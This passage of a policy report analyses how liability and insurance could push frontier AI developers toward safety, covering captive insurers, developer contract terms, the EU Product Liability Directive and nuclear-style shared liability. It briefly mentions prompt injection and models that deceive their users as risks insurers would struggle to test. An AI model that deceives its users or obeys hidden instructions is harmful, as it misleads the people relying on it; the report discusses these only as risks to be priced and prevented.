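| | Captive | Outside insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Group's money at risk | $50 billion | $50 billion |
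| Outside money for victims | $0 | $2 billion |
| Group's yearly saving from halving the risk | $500 million | $520 million |

CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition". If the disaster happens, the victims get $2 billion from the captive and $48 billion from the rest of the group, the same $50 billion they would have got without the policy. If the captive cuts its premium after the developer adopts a safety measure, the group gains nothing, because the captive's income falls by as much as the developer's costs.

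Insuring through a captive keeps the loss within the developer's corporate group, so it doesn't hedge the group's risk or make the group less careful. But it makes the insurance mandate ineffective, because nobody outside the group examines the developer or loses money by misjudging it. Trout expects captives to do little or nothing to correct overconfidence or the pressure to release models quickly. The parent controls the captive, so the captive's managers are unlikely to stop a product launch that the parent's chief executive wants.

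A captive can increase the amount victims can collect when the developer has put its model in a subsidiary with few assets. If that subsidiary has $2 billion and the parent puts another $18 billion into a captive that covers it, victims can collect up to $20 billion instead of $2 billion. The captive then works like a minimum-asset rule, but only if it holds safe assets outside the parent's reach. Captives often lend money back to their parents, and a loan to a developer may be worth very little after that developer causes a catastrophe.

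Captives can also pass risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers. If outside reinsurers took the whole $2 billion and set their price by examining the developer, the arrangement would work much like ordinary insurance. A law could allow captives on that condition, though few reinsurers seem willing to take this risk.

Banning pure captives leaves a gap that Trout's outline doesn't close. In an arrangement called fronting, a licensed insurer issues the policy and passes the risk to the customer's captive for a fee. An A-rated insurer could sell the developer a $2 billion policy and reinsure all of it with the developer's captive. The insurer would still have to pay if the captive couldn't, so it would probably ask for collateral. If the developer posted $2 billion, the insurer would have little reason to inspect the developer's models.

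A very high deductible can have the same effect. If the policy makes the developer repay the insurer for the first $2 billion of a $2 billion claim, the insurer bears only the risk that the developer can't pay. A mandate meant to bring in outside scrutiny would need to set the share of the loss that an independent insurer must keep after deductibles and reinsurance. Regulation RR similarly bars sponsors from hedging the 5% they retain.

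The rating requirement is meant to keep out insurers that couldn't pay. AM Best, the agency Trout mentions, rates insurers' financial strength, but AIG had excellent credit ratings only a few years before its rescue.

### Can insurers tell a safe developer from a careless one?

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance, and it has disappointed people who hoped it would make companies more secure. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) makes the main sceptical case. According to CSIS's summary of Schwarcz and Wolff's research, cyber insurers competed on price and on how much they covered, asked for shallow security measures, and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped to finance further attacks.

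Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers would find it very hard to price an individual AI developer's safety. Cyber premiums depend heavily on easily checked facts, such as a company's size and industry. If AI insurers priced the same way, two developers with equal revenue would pay equal premiums even if one had a much better safety team. This flat premium, shown in the first table, gives neither developer a reason to spend money on care.

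Trout replies that a government agency would also struggle to judge these risks, because most of the experts work for the developers. He adds that insurers that can't price a risk accurately can still attach conditions to coverage. Some cyber insurers require customers to use multi-factor authentication. An AI insurer could require particular defences against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that a model reads.

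This answers only part of the objection, because Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers' conditions were weak too. A rule about logins is also easier to write than one about whether a model will deceive its users. AI researchers often disagree about which tests would reveal such deception, and an insurer can't require a reliable test that doesn't exist yet.

Trout also replies that even crudely priced premiums discourage some risky activity. If premiums rise with a model's number of users, a developer has to consider the added risk before it expands. This wouldn't make each use of the model safer, but it could reduce the total risk. Trout would count that as an improvement because he thinks competition makes developers release models too quickly and too widely. But these premiums would slow a careful developer as much as a careless one of the same size.

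Trout points out that cyber insurers have been good at pricing their risk as a whole. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion of insured losses worldwide, yet American cyber insurers' losses that year were only 32.4% of their premiums. Trout acknowledges that this is little evidence of how well they priced individual customers. Insurers also stayed profitable partly by excluding catastrophes and setting low coverage limits, which his strong mandate would forbid.

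The strong mandate differs from cyber insurance in ways that support Trout's argument. An insurer with five customers and $2 billion at stake on each could keep specialists at every company, which a cyber insurer with thousands of small customers couldn't afford. If it were the only insurer, it also wouldn't lose customers to a less demanding rival. The cyber insurance precedent therefore counts heavily against the weak mandate. The more serious doubt about the strong mandate is whether even a determined insurer would know what to look for.

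Schwarcz and Wolff recommend that regulators require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form. The reports would help under either mandate and be useful even if insurance failed. They would also make it harder for a developer to lower its premium by settling claims quietly.

### Punitive damages and the Bermuda route

Some American states don't let companies insure against punitive damages. Courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, and in New York have held that such cover would defeat the purpose of punishing the company. Other states allow it, though several do so only when an employer has to pay for an employee's misconduct.

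Large companies can often get around these bans by buying cover outside the United States from an insurer in Bermuda. The policy requires disputes to go to private arbitration, often in London, under foreign law. Another version applies New York law except for its ban on insurers paying punitive damages. An American court may therefore never have to decide whether the insurer is allowed to pay.

Companies often buy the offshore policy as a companion to an American one. Suppose a California jury awards $50 million in compensation and $100 million in punitive damages. The American insurer pays the compensation but can't legally pay the punitive damages, so the Bermuda insurer pays those. The company loses only its premiums and any deductible.

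This affects proposals such as Weil's punitive damages for near misses. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* presents punitive damages as a way to deter harm that would "blow through any plausible insurance policy", but an award after a smaller accident might fit within a policy. If a court awarded $400 million after a near miss and the developer had $500 million of offshore cover at a flat premium, the award would cost the developer nothing extra.

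Offshore cover would matter much less for the largest awards. In the clinical-trial example, halving the chance of a $10 billion award saves the developer $500 million a year. If the developer had $500 million of flat-rate offshore cover, it would still save $475 million. An insurer that won't sell $2 billion of catastrophe cover at home is unlikely to sell $10 billion of punitive cover abroad.

The state bans may be a bigger obstacle to Weil's plan than the offshore policies. The plan relies on compulsory insurance, but in California a licensed insurer couldn't pay punitive damages. The developer would have to pay from its own assets or rely on a foreign insurer that the state doesn't supervise, and victims might have no right to claim directly from that insurer.

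A legislature that adopted the plan would therefore have to lift the ban on punitive cover for near-miss awards and require developers to buy that cover from a supervised insurer whose premiums depend on the developer's safety. If it wanted developers to pay the awards themselves, it would have to forbid them to buy punitive cover anywhere. A rule against developers would be easier to enforce than one against a Bermuda insurer, because the state can reach the developer and its accounts. The state could require a senior executive to certify every year that the company has no such policy, with a penalty for a false statement at least as large as the policy's payout.

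## Contracts that shift liability to customers or the government

An insurer charges for the risk it takes on, but a developer may be able to pass risk to its customers or the government for free. A disclaimer or cap in a contract limits what the developer owes its customer. A customer indemnity requires the customer to repay the developer when a third party sues the developer. The government can also indemnify the developer, so that taxpayers cover the damages it owes, or grant it immunity, which stops victims from suing it.

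### A $10 million claim

Suppose a company with 20 employees and $3 million in assets sells an app that advises patients on their medicines. The company pays a frontier AI developer $120,000 a year to use the model that the app runs on. A flaw in the model makes the app recommend a dangerous dose, and a patient suffers $10 million of harm. Assume that both companies are liable to the patient for the full amount and that the developer would have to reimburse the app company unless their contract says otherwise.

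| Arrangement | Developer loses | App company loses | Government pays | Patient's unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special terms | $10 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Cap of one year's fees, patient sues only the app company | $0.12 million | $3 million | $0 | $6.88 million |
| Same cap, patient sues the developer | $10 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Customer indemnity, patient sues the developer | $7 million | $3 million | $0 | $0 |
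| State immunity for the developer | $0 | $3 million | $0 | $7 million |
| State indemnity for the developer | $0 | $0 | $10 million | $0 |

The cap doesn't limit the patient's claim against the developer, because that claim comes from tort law and a contract binds only the parties to it. The patient may have accepted the app's own terms of use, which could limit some claims. But if the wrong dose made the patient crash a car into a pedestrian, the pedestrian would not have agreed to any terms. An immunity would apply to the pedestrian too, because it is a law rather than a contract.

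If the chance of this accident is 2% a year, a fix that halves it saves the developer $100,000 a year when the developer bears the whole loss. The fix saves $70,000 with the customer indemnity, $1,200 with the cap if the patient sues the app company alone, and nothing with either kind of state protection.

### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms provide

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". The cap applies even to negligence and strict product liability. The terms also exclude lost profits, so a business that had to close for a month after a model failure couldn't claim for its lost sales. California law, which governs these terms for customers outside Europe, doesn't let a company limit its liability for harm it causes deliberately.

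OpenAI used the same 12-month cap in its May 2025 services agreement, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates a newer version to January 2026, so these clauses may have changed.

The caps protect customers as well as developers, but neither company applies its cap to indemnities, so a customer that owes an indemnity could have to pay far more than a year's fees.

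Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to their inputs, or to uses that break Anthropic's rules. The part about rule-breaking seems fair, because an app company that goes ahead with a forbidden use is the one that could have prevented the harm. The part about inputs is less clear. The patient's question was an input, so Anthropic could argue that a claim about the answer is "related to" it. A court might well reject that reading, because it would make customers responsible for almost everything the model writes.

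OpenAI's May 2025 indemnity was broader. It covered any outside claim related to "Customer Applications", meaning products that customers build with OpenAI's models, such as the medicine app. The app company would have a defence but would have to pay lawyers to argue it, since California courts generally don't let a company use a broadly worded indemnity to cover its own active negligence.

The indemnity also seems to have broadened. In OpenAI's older *Business Terms*, it covered claims about the customer's input. The May 2025 version refers to "Customer Content", which the older terms define as input and output together. If the definition stayed the same, customers agreed to cover claims about text that OpenAI's own model produced.

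OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for supervising dots, the company's personal agents, and for "actions they take and content they share on your behalf". A stranger harmed by a dot can still sue OpenAI.

### The copyright indemnities developers give in return

Both companies take on one risk for their paying business customers, promising to defend them and pay the damages if a copyright owner sues over a model's output. Anthropic's promise also covers claims about its training data. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's indemnity for outputs had no cap.

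The protection has many exclusions. OpenAI won't pay if the customer should have known the output was likely to infringe, ignored OpenAI's filters or citation tools, or modified the output. Anthropic also excludes modified outputs and outputs the customer combined with someone else's technology. A software company that edits code written by a model and builds it into a larger product could easily lose its protection under either set of terms.

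Like safety conditions in an insurance policy, some of these exclusions give customers a reason to use the filters. The indemnity also leaves the developer to pay for claims over the training data, which it alone chose.

Developers can therefore accept liability for their models when customers insist. They haven't made a similar promise for physical injury, perhaps because customers worry less about it or because the possible losses are much larger.

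### Do developers push liability onto smaller firms?

The Future of Life Institute claims that frontier developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies, which have little ability to test or fix the models. The wording of the contracts mostly supports this. Anthropic makes customers responsible for deciding whether an output suits their purpose, and provides the service "as is". Other AI companies commonly do the same. State of AI, an online compilation, cites March 2025 figures from the contract analysts TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre showing that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 33% offered an intellectual property indemnity.

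A large bank may be able to negotiate better liability terms, but a company with 20 employees usually has to accept the developer's standard ones. A small company also can't easily judge a model's safety, so it is unlikely to demand a lower price for a riskier model. A less careful developer can therefore shift liability to these customers without cutting its price much.

But the terms don't show how often developers enforce them, and a small customer can't cover much of a large loss. If the medicine app caused $1 billion of harm, the company's $3 million would cover 0.3% of it. The indemnity would bankrupt the app company but barely change the developer's incentive to prevent harm. A hospital group with $5 billion could repay the whole amount, so indemnities from rich customers weaken that incentive far more. When a developer's own agent causes the harm, as in the Hugging Face breach, there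 may be no customer to pass the loss to.

The institute's claim is therefore a good argument about fairness to small companies and accidents of a few million dollars, but a weaker one about catastrophes, the subject of its model bill.

### American limits on waivers

The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill that treats AI as a product, would make some of these clauses unenforceable. A developer couldn't use a contract to waive a business customer's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit its liability for harm its product causes. The ban would also apply to the terms ordinary users accept. A $120,000 cap on a $10 million loss looks unreasonable, but a judge would have to decide. The ban on ruling out courts and procedures could also apply to the clauses in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers give up jury trials and class actions.

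The bill doesn't mention customer indemnities. An indemnity leaves the victim's claim intact and makes someone else reimburse the developer, so a court might decide that it doesn't limit liability. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act explicitly voids such indemnities and also bars forced arbitration and liability waivers.

The AI LEAD Act would also help the app company. If the developer is in the lawsuit and can pay, the court would have to dismiss a customer of the developer that neither misused nor substantially modified the model. The patient would then collect from the developer.

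### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It defines software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU: Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes that the directive's recitals treat AI developers as manufacturers. A manufacturer is strictly liable if the victim proves that the product was defective and caused the harm. If the company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company rebuts the presumption.

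Under Article 15, no contract or national law may limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. If the medicine app injured a patient in Germany, the patient could claim the full loss from the app company as the manufacturer, or from the developer if a defect in its model made the app defective. If the developer were based outside the EU, the patient could also claim from its importer or authorised representative.

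The ban protects only the injured person. A company that has paid the patient can seek repayment from the other company under national law, and the directive doesn't stop the two from agreeing to cap the repayment. So the app company might have to pay $10 million and recover only $120,000. The directive's special rule on such claims for small firms lets a manufacturer agree not to seek repayment from a small company that supplied defective software, but it gives no equivalent protection to a small customer of a large AI developer.

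The directive covers fewer harms than the AI LEAD Act:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. A developer could therefore have to pay if its agent wiped a family's photographs, but not if it wiped a hospital's records, unless patients were hurt as a result. Someone who lost their savings through a chatbot's bad advice would have to rely on other laws.

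A company escapes liability for a defect if it proves that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge available while the company controlled the product. This defence could be very important for AI developers, who might use it when a model behaves in a way that no known test could have revealed. Countries may keep existing laws that remove the defence, and may remove it for particular types of product if they can justify doing so.

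The directive applies to products put on the market after December 8, 2026, a date the EU corrected in May. Models that went on sale earlier stay under the 1985 rules, which don't mention software. Member states have until December 9 to write the directive into national law, and they generally can't make its protection stronger or weaker. If a country misses the deadline, people harmed there may have to wait for that protection, because a directive doesn't usually create duties for private companies until the country enacts it.

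### Requests for federal protection

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that AI companies working with the federal government on safety should get liability protections, including relief from state rules on frontier models. Senator Lummis introduced her RISE Act that June. Overriding state law can itself act as immunity, because most American injury claims arise under state law. A federal statute that overrode those claims without replacing them would leave victims with nobody to sue.

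By September 2026 the administration was rejecting such protection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI companies "liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). A week later he said the government would not be a "liability shield" (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026). Eastland expects this position to lead to disputes over who pays (*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). Refusing an exemption doesn't settle how a developer and its customers divide a loss.

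In November the White House's AI task force recommended that federal agencies limit, for the next 12 months, the regulatory liability of AI companies that voluntarily report critical security incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This protection is narrower because it concerns penalties from agencies, so victims could presumably still sue.

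Protecting companies that report incidents can be worthwhile. Suppose an incident carries a $10 million fine, but the agency has only a 30% chance of finding out about it. A developer that stays silent expects to pay $3 million, so it won't report if that means paying the full fine. If the agency cuts the fine to $2.9 million for companies that report, the developer saves money by reporting but still pays almost as much as it expected to before. If the agency waives the fine completely, the developer will report but has less reason to prevent the next incident.

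### The SAFETY Act and vaccine makers

Congress has limited liability in other industries. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, companies were reluctant to sell security products because a failure during another attack could ruin them. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, the Department of Homeland Security can approve an anti-terrorism technology and set the amount of liability insurance its seller must carry. If the technology fails in an act of terrorism, the seller owes no more than that amount and no punitive damages. A higher level of approval gives the seller a defence that can defeat the claims, unless the seller misled the department.

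The act could cover an AI system that screens luggage for explosives, but probably not a general chatbot, and it wouldn't cover an accident with no attacker. A similar law for frontier models would give developers much less incentive to reduce risk. If the government required the developer in the worked example to carry $500 million of insurance and capped its liability there, victims would bear $199.5 billion of the $200 billion in damage. Halving the 2% risk would save the developer only $5 million a year in fairly priced premiums, compared with $500 million a year when its own $50 billion is at risk.

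Companies that buy an approved technology can also claim protection. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM sued more than 1,000 victims. It argued that the act barred their claims because the department had certified its security contractor's services. MGM settled for up to $800 million before a court ruled on the argument.

Vaccines provide the strongest argument for a liability shield. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the American market and threatened the supply. In 1986 Congress created a compensation fund and protected manufacturers from most lawsuits. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the fund.

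The vaccine tax is the same for safe and risky vaccines, so it doesn't reward manufacturers for taking care. Regulators instead check each vaccine's safety before it is sold and monitor it afterwards. No American agency has comparable authority over frontier models, so shielding AI developers from liability would remove their financial incentive to take care without a regulator to replace it.

### Does a shield encourage the right models?

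Supporters of protecting developers from liability can argue that developers collect only part of the value they create, so fear of lawsuits may make them withhold models that would do far more good than harm. For example, a system that diagnoses rare diseases might save thousands of lives a year but injure a few patients, who could sue. Immunity could bring such a system to market.

But immunity would be worth the most to developers of dangerous models. To a developer with $50 billion, immunity from a 2% yearly chance of losing everything is worth $1 billion a year. If the chance is 0.2%, it is worth only $100 million. The government would in effect give the riskier model ten times the subsidy, whether or not that model was more useful. The developer would also have no financial reason to spend even $1 million on a measure that would spare the public $2 billion a year in expected harm.

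Developers wouldn't abandon safety altogether, because they would still care about their reputations and regulators. Pollution rose only modestly after the *Bestfoods* ruling, but that ruling left pollution rules in place, and few comparable rules exist for AI.

A government that wants more medical AI could pay for it directly. If it offered $500 million for a diagnostic system that worked, the developer would earn the money by building one and would still have to pay for any harm the system caused. Officials would sometimes choose the wrong systems to support. If the government instead took on part of the accident risk, it could charge the developer a fee that fell as the model became safer.

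## Liability shared across an industry: nuclear power and the AI versions

American law limits what nuclear plant operators owe after an accident but also makes them pay for each other's accidents. Congress set the limit in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and added the shared charge in 1975. Several proposals for AI borrow from the act, partly because a shared charge gives companies a financial reason to care how safely their rivals operate.

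### How the Price-Anderson Act pays victims

The operator of a nuclear plant takes on all liability to the public for an accident there, whoever caused it. Lawyers call this channelling. Victims don't have to work out whether the operator or the maker of a faulty valve was to blame, but the valve maker has less reason to be careful. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must also waive most of its legal defences.

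The money then comes from two layers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes. Each plant site must carry $500 million of liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If the damage exceeds that, every large reactor in the country owes an equal share of the rest, up to $158.0 million. A 5% surcharge can raise the maximum to $165.9 million. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the total is:

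$500 million + (95 × $165.9 million) ≈ $16.3 billion

Operators pay the shared charge only after a disaster, which is why the act calls it a retrospective premium. They owe at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, or about $2.3 billion a year across the industry, so the last of the money would arrive in the seventh year after the disaster.

Nobody owes anything above the $16.3 billion unless Congress acts. Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

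Until 1982 the federal government covered part of the risk. The original limit was $560 million, made up of $60 million of private insurance and a $500 million federal indemnity. The indemnity shrank as the industry's own cover grew. By the time regulators licensed the 80th large reactor, operators owed up to $5 million per reactor, or $400 million in total, and the first layer, private insurance, had reached $160 million. The industry could then cover the whole $560 million itself.

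### What Three Mile Island cost

Operators have never had to pay the shared charge. The accident that came closest was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had $140 million available, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, paid lost wages, and settled a class action. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

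The Three Mile Island accident led to about $42 million in claims and $29 million in expenses, a total of $71 million, according to a report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021, *The Price-Anderson Act*). Cleaning up the plant cost about $973 million, or 23 times as much as the claims. A nuclear operator therefore has a strong reason to avoid accidents even if it owes the public very little. An AI developer may have less of this incentive, because its model could still work after helping someone attack a power grid.

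### Is the liability limit a subsidy?

Critics call the limit a subsidy because operators don't pay to insure against harm above it. For an accident like the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, in which three reactors released radiation, the American limit would be $47.8 billion, because the shared charge applies separately to each reactor that fails. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports of more than $90 billion in damages to the public from Fukushima, and Arceneaux and colleagues put the total damage at over $200 billion.

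Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000.

The main reason for the spread is that nobody knows how likely a disaster is. Suppose an accident at one reactor would cause $100 billion of harm, $83.7 billion of it above the limit. The expected uncovered harm is about $840,000 a year if the annual chance of such an accident is 1 in 100,000, and $8.4 million if it is 1 in 10,000. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of damage to a reactor core at 5% over ten years, apparently for all American reactors together, or roughly 1 in 19,000 a year for each. But the core damage at Three Mile Island did not lead to a disaster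 on this scale, so disasters must be a good deal rarer than core damage.

Defenders answer that the act has cost taxpayers almost nothing and gives victims a reliable source of money. Trout adds that a company can't pay more than its assets anyway, so a legal limit well above those assets, backed by compulsory insurance, is an improvement.

This is a good argument about compensation but a weaker one about deterrence. Suppose a utility with $10 billion in assets has an accident that causes $100 billion of harm. With unlimited liability and no insurance, the victims get $10 billion and the utility loses everything. Under the act, the victims get $16.3 billion, but the utility itself owes only $165.9 million of that. The utility also loses the reactor, which may be the larger part of its incentive to prevent accidents.

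### Why one operator can't hedge the pressure away

An operator owes the same shared charge whether the accident happens at its own plant or someone else's, so the charge gives it little reason to make its own plant safer. It does give the operator a reason to worry about the other 94 reactors. If each reactor had a different owner and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster each year, an operator would expect to pay about $1,700 a year for its own accidents and $156,000 for everyone else's.

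Hedging weakens this kind of incentive less than it does in securitization, where a sponsor that hedges its 5% stake removes the financial pressure the stake was supposed to create. A nuclear operator that bought cover for its shared charge would no longer have a financial reason to care about other plants. But the owners of the other 94 reactors would still lose money if that operator had an accident, and it can't hedge their exposure. If all of them bought cover, they would need almost $16 billion, more than 30 times what insurers sell for a single site, and whoever sold that much would want to inspect the plants.

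A utility could still pass the charge on to its customers, who can't inspect a reactor, if it persuaded its state regulator to allow this. An operator could also fail to pay. Under the master policy in the eCFR's *§ 140.109 Appendix I*, the second layer contains only the charges that insurers receive, plus a contingent amount from the insurers themselves. To reduce this risk, federal rules require operators to show every year that they could pay.

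The expected charges are also small relative to revenue. Even if disasters were ten times as likely as in the example, a reactor with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue would expect to pay about $1.6 million a year.

### How nuclear insurers inspect and price plants

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, writes all the liability policies. In 2025 a site with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1 million for its $500 million of cover, or 0.22% of the limit. Trout estimates that AI catastrophe cover would cost 6% to 10% of the limit, which is at least 27 times as high a rate.

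There have been too few accidents for the insurers to set premiums from past claims alone. According to Trout, they model how an accident could develop, regularly send specialist engineers to inspect plants, and share their findings and recommendations with operators. The pool has no competitor for this cover, so it doesn't face the problems that discourage competing insurers from investing in safety.

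Operators also insure their own property through a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Member utilities must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island to inspect plants and spread good practice. When one utility did not act on the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

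The Substack writer aashishreddy argues that operators created the institute partly because one company's negligence could cost them all money. That may have been one motive, but the shared charge was only $5 million per reactor at the time. They were probably motivated far more by fear that another accident would turn the public against nuclear power or bring much stricter regulation. Trout himself lists public trust and the threat of regulation among the features that made self-regulation work.

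### Friedman's shared liability for AI developers

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) proposes a version for AI with a much larger shared charge. If a developer caused a catastrophe it couldn't fully pay for, the other frontier developers would cover the rest. The plan is modeled on the guaranty funds through which American insurers pay the customers of a failed insurer. A court would still have to find the first developer liable, so the plan would add little if courts rarely did.

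The other developers would pay in proportion to how risky they are, which a formula would estimate from factors such as the computing power they use, the size of their models and their AI revenue.

Suppose there are five developers like the one in the worked example, each with $50 billion and a 2% yearly chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. If one causes a disaster, it pays $50 billion and the other four pay $37.5 billion each. The table shows the result under this rule and some variations, in billions of dollars. The last two columns show the yearly saving if one developer halves its risk.

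| Rule | Developer pays | Each rival pays | Developer saves | Four rivals save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rivals pay once the developer has nothing left | 50 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Rivals pay everything above $20 billion | 20 | 45 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Developer is a subsidiary with $2 billion | 2 | 49.5 | 0.02 | 1.98 |

The developer still wouldn't buy the $1 billion safety measure by itself. But under the second rule, the measure would save the five companies a combined $2 billion a year, the full benefit to society. The rivals could offer to pay $600 million towards it, and all five companies would be better off.

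Friedman's simplest answer to moral hazard, the worry that developers would rely on their rivals to pay for harm they cause, is an exhaustion threshold. The rivals pay nothing until the responsible developer has spent everything it has, so its own incentive to avoid harm stays the same.

He also sees a case for a lower threshold, because a bankrupt developer might have been close to a breakthrough in safety, or its staff and technology might end up with a less scrupulous owner. But a lower threshold leaves the developer with less to lose and its rivals with more, as the third row shows. To limit this moral hazard, he suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the developer must repay, and denying it government grants. He adds that moral hazard exists already, since victims bear whatever a bankrupt developer can't pay. Moving that loss to rivals at least puts it on companies that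 can do something about it.

Shared liability works only if rivals can influence each other. A developer that expects its rivals to adopt a safety measure saves money by not adopting it, because it benefits from their caution anyway. Friedman expects companies to sign safety agreements, share tools for controlling AI systems, and form mutual insurers. All of these require a way to punish companies that break their promises or refuse to join.

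**The riskiness formula** creates poor incentives because it rewards developers for using less computing power but not for doing better safety work. In the example, a developer could save $600 million a year by using less computing power to cut its share of each rival's unpaid damages from 25% to 20%. Friedman compares the formula to the one that sets American banks' deposit insurance fees, but regulators can check the bank formula against records of hundreds of failed banks.

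### Would the rivals be able to pay?

A reactor's share of the second layer is about 1%. With five AI developers, each rival would owe a quarter of the unpaid damages and would lose three-quarters of its assets in one disaster. Monitoring is easier in such a small group, because each company has only four others to watch and a great deal to lose. But hedging is also more damaging, because one rival that hedges its charge removes a quarter of the pressure on the developer, compared with about 1% for one nuclear operator.

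Limiting each rival's charge would protect the industry but weaken its incentive to reduce risk. With a limit of $10 billion per rival, the victims would get $90 billion, and halving one developer's risk would save the five companies $0.9 billion a year. The measure that halves the risk would then no longer be worth its cost. It would be worth its cost only if the limit were above $12.5 billion.

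The same disaster may also destroy much of the rivals' value. If it halved their assets, they could pay only $100 billion between them, and the victims would get $150 billion in all. Halving the risk would still save the five companies $1.5 billion a year, so the measure would still be worth buying. If the disaster destroyed 80% of the rivals' assets, the saving would fall to $0.9 billion a year, and the measure would no longer be worth buying.

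Developers also have some reason to watch each other already, because a common shock would hurt them all. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body by September 2026, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, though no law made them liable for each other. But a small accident at one company might help the others by sending them its customers.

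**Foreign developers.** A reactor needs a licence in the country where it stands, but people in America can download a model from a developer that has no American office. If that developer is outside the scheme, people harmed by its model get nothing from the pool. If the law made members pay for outsiders, they would be covering companies they couldn't inspect. Members would also have higher costs than outsiders, since in the example each member expects to pay $3 billion a year for its rivals' disasters. Making membership a condition of doing business in America would reach foreign companies that sell there, but not those that only publish their models. Nuclear countries have a convention for helping each other after accidents, but it would add only about $57 million for an accident in the United States.

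A size threshold can leave gaps at home too. Operators don't owe the shared charge for reactors below 100 megawatts. The operator of a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors, 462 megawatts in total, would pay nothing into the second layer, while the operator of a single 100-megawatt reactor would owe the full amount. An AI rule with a computing threshold could similarly exempt a company that trained several models just below it.

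**Antitrust law** limits agreements between competitors. Friedman thinks courts would probably accept genuine safety agreements, but he suggests that the statute explicitly exempt them to remove any doubt. Sharing test results should be easy to exempt. Agreeing to delay a dangerous model might do far more for safety, but it would be harder to exempt because five companies that agree when to release products look very much like a cartel. A regulator could approve such delays case by case, though this would give up some of the speed that Friedman counts as an advantage over regulation.

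**Thinly capitalised members** are a serious weakness. In the last row of the table, a technology group has put its AI work in a subsidiary with $2 billion. If the subsidiary causes the disaster, the exhaustion threshold is only $2 billion and its rivals pay $198 billion. If a rival causes it, the subsidiary can pay at most $2 billion of its $37.5 billion share. Developers that kept their assets in the liable company would be subsidising those that didn't, and might decide to copy them. Requiring every member to provide a guarantee from its parent would solve this, and well-funded members would at least have good reason to lobby for that rule.

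### A mutual insurer owned by developers

In September 2026, Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani proposed in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that frontier developers insure each other through a mutual. All three work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so they have a professional interest in AI insurance, although the developers would own the mutual.

They argue that courts are slow and poorly equipped for the job, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without experts investigating what went wrong. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pay for shared safety research. In an earlier article, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist point to the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build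 in brick and improved firefighting equipment.

A mutual gives developers a way to influence each other, which Friedman's rule alone does not. It can require inspections in its policies, charge careless members more and refuse to cover a company that breaks the rules. Peer review could also bring outsiders who understand the technology into a developer's investigation of its own accident.

The money saved would be a much smaller part of the benefit. Suppose the five developers each put $4 billion into a mutual. If one caused the $200 billion disaster, the victims would get the $20 billion in the mutual and that developer's other $46 billion. The other four members would lose $16 billion. Halving that developer's risk would save the group $0.66 billion a year, which isn't enough to pay for the $1 billion measure.

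Members might also go easy on each other, since whoever reviews an accident one year could be under review the next. They would share an interest in keeping embarrassing findings from victims' lawyers. The nuclear institute could take its warnings to a regulator with the power to shut a plant. An AI mutual would need a similar authority to turn to when a member ignored its warnings, especially if that member were its largest contributor.

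### The government as insurer of last resort

In 2024, Trout proposed compulsory government indemnity for any developer training a model above a certain level of computing power. The developer would pay a fee for each training run.

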